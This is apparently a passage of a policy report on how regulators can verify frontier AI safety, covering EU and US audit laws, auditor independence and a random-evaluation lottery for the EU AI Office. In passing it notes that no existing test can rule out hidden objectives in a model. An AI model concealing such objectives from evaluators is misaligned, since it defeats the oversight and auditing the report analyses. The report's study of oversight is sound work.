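In the Commission's survey, most notified bodies said that a certificate covering both a product and the manufacturer's quality system took 13 to 18 months. On average, the manufacturer had the application for 58% of the time, while it prepared documents or answered questions. If a certificate takes 16 months, the notified body has the file for less than seven of them, and doubling its speed would save a little over three months.

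The EU responded mainly by giving manufacturers more time. By early 2023 it was clear that many old certificates would expire before they could be replaced, and that hospitals might lose devices they relied on. The EU extended certificates due to expire by May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024.

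The number of certificates under this regulation and a companion law on laboratory tests then rose from 2,780 in 2022 to 5,627 in 2023 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). Team-NB's members had issued 17,260 by the end of 2025. But growth slowed that year, and the notified bodies cut staff because their workload had fallen.

Surprisingly, notified bodies cut staff while thousands of manufacturers were still waiting. One likely explanation is that manufacturers who had until 2027 or 2028 were in less of a hurry to prepare their documents. A notified body can't charge for a file that the manufacturer hasn't finished, so it has no reason to keep staff idle until it arrives. If so, the extension prevented a shortage of devices but also reduced the demand that was leading notified bodies to build capacity. Part of the queue may have moved to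 just before the new deadlines.

Notified bodies charge for their work, so they can hire when applications increase. The AI Office can't, because its budget doesn't depend on how many models companies release. Postponement was also safer for devices than it would be for frontier AI, because the extension covered products that had passed an earlier check and that doctors had often used for years. The leading AI model has typically held first place for only a few weeks, and no earlier law required anyone to check it.

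### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. American law lets the agency delegate much of this work to the manufacturer. From 2009, Boeing ran an organisation of its own employees who made certification decisions on the FAA's behalf, under the agency's supervision.

About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had just over 40 people, about as many as the AI Office's safety unit. The FAA could choose which parts of a design to examine itself, and it left more to Boeing as the 737 MAX project went on.

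Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, but during development extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA specialists who might have objected didn't have a full account of the change.

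In a review published in October 2019, the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities from nine other jurisdictions concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The House transportation committee found in September 2020 that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient. It also published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

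The survey answers matter for any oversight system that relies on a company's own staff. The FAA had about 1,500 potential witnesses inside Boeing, but they depended on Boeing for their careers, and the survey results stayed inside the company.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. It also took over the final inspection of each new plane and returned part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, and later changes to them, to the FAA. It also limited the agency's ability to delegate review of critical design features before examining the assumptions behind them. More inspectors might have helped before the crashes, but an inspector relying on the original description of MCAS would have been checking a design that Boeing had since changed.

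Frontier AI has a similar weakness, since providers mostly decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Otherwise, aviation regulators have big advantages over AI regulators. Engineers have agreed methods for estimating how often a sensor will fail and what happens when it does. Crashes are public and investigators usually recover the flight recorders, whereas an AI model could help someone commit a crime without leaving any sign of which model it was. The FAA also has to approve a design before anyone uses it. Yet even a regulator with that power, decades of experience and accepted methods can lose track of what it has delegated.

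### The Digital Services Act as a contrary case

The EU enforced its Digital Services Act despite a lack of capacity. The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The first companies had to comply from late August 2023.

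Under the law, the Commission charges the companies an annual fee of up to 0.05% of each company's worldwide profit to cover the cost of supervising them. The first round raised about €45 million, close to the €46.5 million that Transformer reported for the AI Office. The AI Act has no such fee. The Commission could also draw on its officials' experience with competition cases.

The fee's cap depends on profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however much work it creates for the regulator. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. It ruled that the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it kept the fees in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake.

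The Commission opened its first case, against X, in December 2023, less than four months after the duties began. In April 2024 it opened one against TikTok over an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards in the EU, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding in August, 105 days after opening the case.

The Commission did not impose its first fine under the Digital Services Act until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, about two years after opening the case. It found that X's blue ticks misled users about whose identity had been verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. Officials could establish much of this by using the website, reading its terms and trying out the archive. The harder question of whether X did enough against illegal content and manipulation was still open.

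So the Commission first succeeded with the duties that were easiest to check, as deterrence theory would predict. If the AI Office did the same, even a quick series of fines for missing documents or refused access would be little evidence that it could find a dangerous capability that a provider had missed or concealed.

### What cured which shortfall

| Case | Main shortfall | Main response | What remained |
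|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Staff did not use the methods and expert help available | Better procedures, then more staff | Employers still decide whether the law covers them |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Too few staff, and some faulty assumptions | Hiring, combined assessments, repeated evaluations | New chemical reviews still late years afterwards |
| Medical Device Regulation | Too few designated bodies, and slow manufacturers | Extensions | A long queue, and bodies that cut staff |
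| 737 MAX | The FAA did not know what had changed | Compulsory disclosure, less delegation | Continued dependence on Boeing's staff |
| Digital Services Act | A new team to build | A fee, experienced officials, easy cases first | The harder duties took longer |

Money helped most under the Digital Services Act, where the Commission already had legal powers and experienced staff and knew how to recognise breaches. It would probably have helped the EPA as much if it had arrived in 2016, before the backlog formed. An agency with enough staff to handle new applications but not the backlog will never catch up.

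The extension allowed more time to certify medical devices, and the number of certificates rose sixfold in three years. It is hard to say how much of that rise the extension caused, because the number of notified bodies was already growing before 2023, but it clearly prevented the old certificates from expiring all at once. Delay alone would not have helped the FAA, which already had years to examine the 737 MAX.

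The New York department needed a better method, and an inexpensive one would have been enough, since the Comptroller's staff found far more in the same documents. The FAA needed to be told about design changes, because even a larger staff could not have examined changes it didn't know about. Neither regulator needed a scientific discovery. None of the five cases shows how to deal with a claim that no existing test can settle, such as the absence of hidden objectives in a model, so a legislature can't use them to estimate how long it would take to develop such a test or whether the research would succeed.

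These five chosen cases also can't show how often new regulators fail. Four of the five fell badly short, but auditors and parliamentary committees investigate agencies that seem to be in trouble, so the best-documented cases are disproportionately bad ones. To estimate the failure rate, a researcher would have to list every supervisory duty that, say, the EU and Congress created over ten years, before knowing how each turned out, and then compare the results. The results would still be hard to put on one scale, because the EPA's shortfall appears as late reviews and the FAA's as deaths.

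The Digital Services Act shows that a new regulator can begin enforcement before its team is complete, and New York's experience shows that even a simple, well-defined audit may not reveal most breaches. The EPA's record shows that a strict legal deadline doesn't guarantee the staff to meet it, even after several years of official warnings. Anyone who proposes replacing the AI Act's "may" with "shall" would have to explain why the EU would fund the AI Office better than Congress funded the EPA.

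## Handing the checking to private auditors

A legislature that can't count on funding enough inspectors can require companies to pay private firms to audit them. New York City did this with hiring software, and the EU does it with medical devices. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to do it with frontier AI, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

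Delegation changes the regulator's job from testing models to judging auditors. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer is complying because all 40 of the test records it read followed the developer's procedures. If the auditor picked the 40 at random from thousands, the official can use the 3/n rule to conclude, with 95% confidence, that less than about 7.5% of all the records broke procedure. If the developer picked them, they are almost no evidence about the rest. The official also has to know whether such records would reveal a badly designed test, and someone who has never run an evaluation would probably overlook that question. The state can therefore manage with fewer skilled people, but it still needs some who could have done the audit themselves.

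### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

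From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

The auditor has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Section 10 mostly requires the developer to describe how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds and securing model weights, and then to do what it described. An auditor could therefore properly pass a developer that faithfully followed a weak plan.

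But Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section has to ask what evidence supports that claim. The section also covers the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to the state, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for verifying such summaries in the California and New York laws, so Illinois has added at least a partial one. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, which the audit does not cover.

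The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify under that wording by having hired a few specialists.

The Act guarantees access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing the model. An auditor could argue that a model is a "material", though a developer might disagree. The developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These limits reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder to check the auditor's work later.

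The developer reads the finished report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why. Under the Act, officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted version. But the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

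Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. He will know at once if a developer has skipped its audit, because no report will arrive. But if an audit takes 100 person-weeks at $10,000 a week (both figures are guesses), it costs $1 million, as much as the maximum first fine. That fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

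Illinois has at least avoided one of the AI Office's problems by requiring its agency to charge large developers their share of the cost of administering the Act. The agency's income can therefore grow with its work, as the Commission's does under the Digital Services Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use much the same definitions and thresholds as Illinois's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both require published frameworks and reports but no audit. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Office of Emergency Services receives confidential incident reports and the Attorney General enforces penalties. New York's law creates a frontier AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services. That office has to assess developers' submissions without an auditor's report.

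California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors rather than developers. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also decide how it will suspend or remove them. Each designated organisation files a yearly report on its methods, funding and governance, available to the agency and the legislature. The report doesn't have to include what the organisation found at any company.

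SB 813 also states that it does not require anyone to hire one of these organisations. The office of the bill's author, Sen. McNerney, calls the framework voluntary but also credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". The law establishes a way to recognise evaluators, but companies can still decline to use them.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General. Registration gives an auditor a number and a public entry but, unlike designation under SB 813, it doesn't certify expertise.

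| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, mainly | Auditors of AI systems |
| What the auditor concludes | Whether the developer substantially complied with Section 10 | No audit required | Depends on the audit |
| Who approves auditors | Nobody; the developer chooses | – | The state designates some and registers others |
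| Guaranteed access | Materials reasonably necessary | – | None that SB 813 sets |
| Who reads the report | The developer, then the state and public with redactions | The public reads frameworks; state offices read confidential reports | The client |

Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for designating auditors are due, and a year before California's registry has to open. So developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before any state has designated one.

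MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". She may be right about new legislation, but no law already passed requires a frontier developer to be audited in 2027.

### How much a clean audit is worth

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The extent of that shift depends on whether auditors find and report serious breaches.

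Let q be the share of developers with a serious breach, f the chance that the auditor finds it, and r the chance that the auditor reports it. If auditors never invent breaches, the chance that a developer with a clean report is nonetheless in serious breach is

q × (1 − f × r) ÷ (1 − q × f × r)

Suppose that one developer in five has a serious breach.

| | Auditor reports 60% of what it finds | Auditor reports everything it finds |
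|---|---|---|
| Finds 50% of breaches | 15% | 11% |
| Finds 90% of breaches | 10% | 2% |

With a mediocre and timid auditor, a clean report lowers the official's estimate only from 20% to 15%. Independence rules raise r, and better access and skill raise f. Improving only one of them leaves the estimate at 10% or more, so a state that writes strict conflict-of-interest rules but lets auditors see only documents will gain much less than it might expect. For a claim that no test can check, f is close to zero, and a clean report leaves the estimate at about 20% even if the auditor is honest.

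An official can't determine f or r from the report, and estimating either requires people who can test models. He could estimate f by planting known faults in a practice audit and counting how many the auditor finds. To estimate r, he would have to repeat parts of real audits and compare the results.

### Who could do the work

A few outside nonprofits and companies, including METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Irregular, already examine frontier developers or their models. METR, Apollo and FAR.AI each had only dozens of staff in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, but it is a government body, not an auditor for hire. None of this work was an audit of compliance with a statute.

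The audits would require few people. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that would fall under a federal draft with the same $500 million threshold. If five developers each needed 100 person-weeks of auditing a year, 11 or 12 full-time auditors could do the work.

It is harder to find auditors who understand a frontier model and can show that they are independent of the company that made it. Most people with direct experience gained it at one of the companies they would be auditing, and may still own its shares. Illinois bars an audit if the developer or the auditing firm has a financial interest in the other. For individual staff, it requires only that the report disclose their conflicts. On a literal reading, a former OpenAI engineer who owns OpenAI shares could help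 audit OpenAI if the report disclosed that conflict.

OpenAI supplied the computing credits for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is also unclear whether an auditor that accepts such credits from a developer for its other research has acquired a financial interest in that developer. Auditors who now rely on free computing may want to settle this before 2028.

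Large accounting firms have the staff and long experience with conflicts of interest, but little experience with frontier models. AB 1405 makes it easier for them to enter the market by exempting licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them. The board would also investigate complaints about their AI audits, so it would need to find someone who can judge the quality of those audits.

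### What auditors would measure against

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, built up over decades, but nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether a company tested a model thoroughly enough.

This gap was the California Chamber of Commerce's main objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal's report of a hearing on the bill, the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, called it premature because a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied in effect that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts and that AI needs the same. His comparison supports having auditors, but financial auditors can check a company's cash against its bank's records, and AI auditors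 have no comparable outside record of what a model can do. Bennett was right that standards were missing, but waiting may not produce them, since there is little reason to write auditing standards before audits are required.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers removed the commission. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether to designate them as verifiers. Verifiers can then replace a benchmark that has become too easy without waiting for a new law. The state has again avoided writing the tests, but its officials still need expertise because they can't sensibly approve a method without understanding it.

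The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Rivals may be good at spotting each other's excuses, though they share an interest in cheap audits.

The most developed proposal for a standard is a paper by Brundage and colleagues that defines four levels of assurance. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. He and his colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, so the second is the most a statute could realistically require. SB 315 doesn't mention levels, so an Illinois auditor who relied heavily on the developer's statements and one who tested them independently could both write "substantially complied". A reader would have to work out the difference from the methodology section, which the developer may have redacted.

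### Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays

Illinois forbids a developer to make any payment depend on an audit's results, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. If five developers divide their business among three auditors, an auditor that loses one client might lose half or all of its income from frontier audits. That gives auditors a reason to please their clients even if no client threatens to leave.

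The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The economists made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Auditors' measurements are also easier to repeat at a factory than at an AI company.

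SB 315 contains none of these three remedies, but Illinois could add one cheaply. Its agency already collects a fee from every large developer, so if the legislature raised the fee to cover the audits, the agency could pay the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder with only three or four qualified firms, some of which might have conflicts of interest. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers choose from a state list but require them to change auditors every few years.

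To repeat parts of audits, a state would have to hire testers. The closest available figure for what a state might spend on overseeing auditors comes from the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The Government Operations Agency estimated that running the bill's registry of auditors, as then drafted, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. It would cover auditors of many kinds of AI, so the cost for frontier AI alone would be lower. Registering auditors wouldn't tell the state whether they were any good. If each tester cost $250,000, which is a guess, $5 million would pay for 20 testers, equal to a sizeable fraction of the staff of the AI Office's safety unit.

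California also considered giving companies a legal reason to seek out verifiers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill, under which courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a recognised body had certified its model before the model injured someone. The injured person could still have tried to prove otherwise. This would have created demand for audits without requiring them, but a certificate from a lenient body would have given a developer the same legal protection as one from a strict body. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard but doesn't have to treat it as conclusive. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to be audited at all.

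### Audits of paperwork

An auditor who works only from the developer's documents can confirm that someone ran a required test and that a manager signed the result, but not that the test was sound.

SB 315 may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks. Failing to comply with its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million, and from 2028 an auditor will be looking for such failures. A promise to "run at least 300 attempts at each task with safeguards removed" is easy to break and easy to check, so a lawyer advising the developer would prefer a promise to "conduct appropriate testing". The framework is public, so critics can complain if it is vague, and a developer that materially weakens it must publish a justification within 30 days. A minimum standard in the law would be a stronger remedy because developers would no longer benefit from promising less.

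Annual audits can also miss changes. If a developer releases three important models a year, an auditor who examines one in depth learns little about the other two, and SB 315 doesn't say how many an audit should cover. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that auditors need a list of changes since the last audit as much as a description of the current system. Illinois could require developers to give auditors a list that includes changes to internal models and minor updates.

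### Shared staff

The EU and the two states treat an evaluator's past and future jobs quite differently.

| | EU experts under the AI Act | California, AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The Commission | The client | The developer |
| Past work for the company | The Commission must consider contracts over at least the previous 12 months | Barred if the relationship would reasonably be expected to impair independence | No look-back; the firm can have no current financial interest |
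| Later work for the company | No restriction | No job talks during the audit | No restriction |

California nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of AB 1405 analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law replaced both periods with a general test of independence and a ban on seeking or accepting a job while the audit is under way. An auditor could therefore join the company within days of finishing the audit, provided that nobody had discussed the job beforehand.

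A general test can catch conflicts that a fixed period would miss, such as a large research grant that ended 13 months ago. But it is harder to enforce, because people can disagree about what is reasonable, while a 12-month limit only requires checking dates. The EU's rule requires the Commission to weigh an expert's recent contracts but still allows it to appoint the expert.

The EU's main advantage is that an expert works for the Commission rather than for the provider, so an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has to please the regulator. If the regulator wants the truth, this gives evaluators a better incentive than Illinois auditors will have, even without any look-back. But a regulator that had publicly vouched for a company might prefer not to hear bad news.

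Strict periods would also remove people the states can't easily replace. If a state needs 12 auditors and only 40 people are qualified, a rule that excluded half of them for recent work at a developer would leave 20, some of whom wouldn't want the job. That is a reason to phase the rules in, as Uuk proposed for the EU, with dates fixed in advance so firms have time to train newcomers.

### Pledges to embed evaluators

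On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that committed the company to embedding outside evaluators within it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. AP reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee it.

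An embedded evaluator could learn things that an annual auditor would miss. Someone who works inside a company every day can notice that a new internal model has more permissions than the last one, or that engineers have stopped taking a test seriously, and could ask them about it informally. An Illinois auditor has a right to "materials", which may not include any of this. The pledges could also take effect sooner, since Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028.

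But the company can set the terms, and change or end them. Illinois law requires auditors to report deviations and developers to publish the report, though with redactions. An embedded evaluator has no such protection unless his contract provides it. He also risks coming to see his colleagues' problems as his own, as Boeing's staff did. An evaluator who found something serious would be in a much stronger position if his contract let him report it to a regulator without the company's permission.

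The Accord's external audits are even harder to enforce, because a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring the auditor. However, the Accord covers Nvidia, a chipmaker that might not count as a frontier developer under every state law. Political pressure from the White House might also influence companies more than a $1 million fine would, as long as the White House remains interested.

Developers could make either pledge binding without a new statute. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, and Illinois will from 2028. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that outside evaluators would have permanent access to its internal models, shutting them out would break state law. Anthropic could still amend the framework, but in Illinois it would have to publish and justify the change. Whether the companies put the pledge in their frameworks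 is therefore a fair test of how committed they are to it.

### Congress and the state laws

Federal law could replace much of this before the first Illinois audit. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models.

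In exchange, the draft offered stronger audits than any state requires. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, personnel and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost 30 times Illinois's maximum for a first violation. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would certify the auditors and receive $300 million over three years. But the audit requirements would expire after those three years unless Congress renewed them, and auditors might have learned to do the work well only by about then.

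Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the bill on catastrophic risk, keeps outside review by independent verification organisations. As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

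On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would stay in force (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, argued for one national standard, which a floor wouldn't provide because each state could still add its own stricter rules.

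It may also be hard to say which of two audit laws is stricter. A federal audit every six months with access to systems looks stricter than an annual one based on materials. But if the federal report went only to CAISI, Illinois's law would be stricter on disclosure because it requires publication. A court might have to compare the laws clause by clause.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They think the states may still move faster than Congress. Trahan will be in the majority, which probably makes a federal floor more likely than a freeze on state laws.

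Section 17 of Illinois's SB 315 requires the state's emergency management agency to designate any federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow those federal rules counts as complying in Illinois to the extent that it follows them. The agency's officials will have to decide whether federal and state audits are equally good, possibly before they have read a report from either.

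## Matching the commitment to the capacity

Private audits are one way to narrow a verification gap. A legislature can also start the duties later, promise fewer checks, make developers prove that their models are safe, pay for more capacity, or share capacity with other countries. None of these works for every kind of shortfall.

### The EU's decision to wait

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses and a separate category from frontier models. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start applying. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and education, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

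Lawmakers said they moved the date mainly because the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late. They wrote that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs.

The postponement doesn't cover general-purpose models, whose providers must still meet the duties that began in August 2025, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The AI Office's new role in supervising finished AI systems also adds to its work. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before they go on sale. The Office also gained powers to inspect premises and impose periodic penalties, though these apply to AI systems rather than the underlying models.

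In a recital, lawmakers wrote that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the Office, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But recitals explain a law and don't create duties on their own, and this one makes the resources subject to the EU's budget. The jobs the Commission has advertised for 2027 aren't permanent.

### Fixed dates and readiness triggers

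The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls a "readiness-linked stop-the-clock mechanism". According to Pinsent Masons, the November 2025 proposal set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. The final law kept those dates but made them fixed.

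With a readiness trigger, companies don't have to comply before anyone can tell them how. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as a reason for the postponement. But the Commission would have judged whether its own preparations were complete, and companies that help write the standards could have gained time by writing them slowly. Nobody could have planned for a particular date until the Commission made its decision.

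A fixed date pressures everyone to prepare, as long as they believe it will hold. The old date was fixed too, and a company that had paid to comply by August 2026 gained nothing over one that had bet on a delay. The Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, but some probably will.

There is a good case for the delay itself. In November 2026, 16 member states still had no formally appointed authority, so without the delay the high-risk rules would have begun in much of the EU before it was settled who would enforce them. Countries might also have interpreted the rules differently.

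The main drawback is that products launched before the rules start can stay exempt. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system by then, it can keep selling identical ones without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore escape the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

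Lawmakers also tried to increase the supply of assessors. Under certain conditions, bodies that already certify products may assess high-risk AI for 18 months from July 2026. That permission appears to expire in January 2028, about six months before the rules for those products begin, so the bodies will need a separate AI designation by then.

A similar delay would be harder to defend for frontier models. The leading model changes about every seven weeks, or roughly ten times in 16 months. Lawmakers could instead set the timing of each duty separately. Duties to keep test logs, report incidents and give access need no new science, so they can start on a fixed date. A duty that depends on a test nobody can yet run could wait for the test, if an independent body decides when the test is ready and the law sets a deadline. If the test still doesn't exist by then, lawmakers will face the same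 decision again, but they will at least have several years of records.

### Promising fewer checks

Narrowing the scope of a commitment saves staff and time immediately, and the regulator can usually do it without anyone's permission, but choosing what to leave out is difficult.

One option is to cover fewer companies. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), OpenAI wanted these duties to apply to a small group of laboratories with the resources to build frontier models, and not to start-ups and researchers.

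In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of November 2026, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommend stronger testing for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while letting lower-risk ones go ahead faster. Setting requirements by use fits the danger better than setting them by developer, but it is harder to administer. Officials can quickly list the leading laboratories, but they would have to investigate to find out how much autonomy customers give a model.

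With either line, companies know in advance which duties nobody will check. Random selection avoids this.

### A lottery for deep evaluations

Suppose again that five providers each release three important models a year, that each model could pose four dangers, and that the AI Office can manage nine evaluations. There are 60 combinations of model and danger. The Office could spread its nine evaluations in several ways:

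| Plan | Combinations in the draw | Chance of a check for each | Combinations with no chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from everything | 60 | 15% | 0 |
| Draw from cyberattacks only | 15 | 60% | 45 |
| Check three providers for cyberattacks every time | 9 | 100% | 51 |
| Six evaluations for cyberattacks, three for the rest | 60 | 40% for cyberattacks, 7% for the rest | 0 |

Take the imaginary provider from the deterrence example, which spends €30 million on compliance and faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it spreads the money evenly over its 12 combinations, skipping the work on one of them saves €2.5 million. With a 15% chance of a check, the expected fine exceeds that saving if an evaluation has a detection probability of only 2.8%:

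2.5 ÷ (0.15 × 600) ≈ 0.028

If the Commission would impose only a tenth of the maximum fine for one skipped test, the probability of detection has to reach 28%. That is still achievable for dangers that evaluators know how to test.

A lottery works much better against a provider that skips all 12. The chance that the draw includes at least one of them is 86% (1 − 0.85¹²).

The Office should make a separate random draw each time a model comes out. If it chose nine models in January, it would miss those released later, and if it did its nine evaluations as models came out, companies could relax once it had finished. With separate draws, each model's chance of being evaluated stays at 15% all year, but the number of evaluations varies from year to year. In about one year in ten the Office would have to do 13 or more, so it would need spare capacity or a contractor on call.

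Random selection works as a deterrent, but it is a poor way to find honest mistakes. With a 15% chance of a check, 85% of combinations go unexamined, and a provider that sincerely believes its model is safe won't look harder because it might be checked. For a danger that could kill large numbers of people, the Office should check the most capable models every time and select randomly from the rest.

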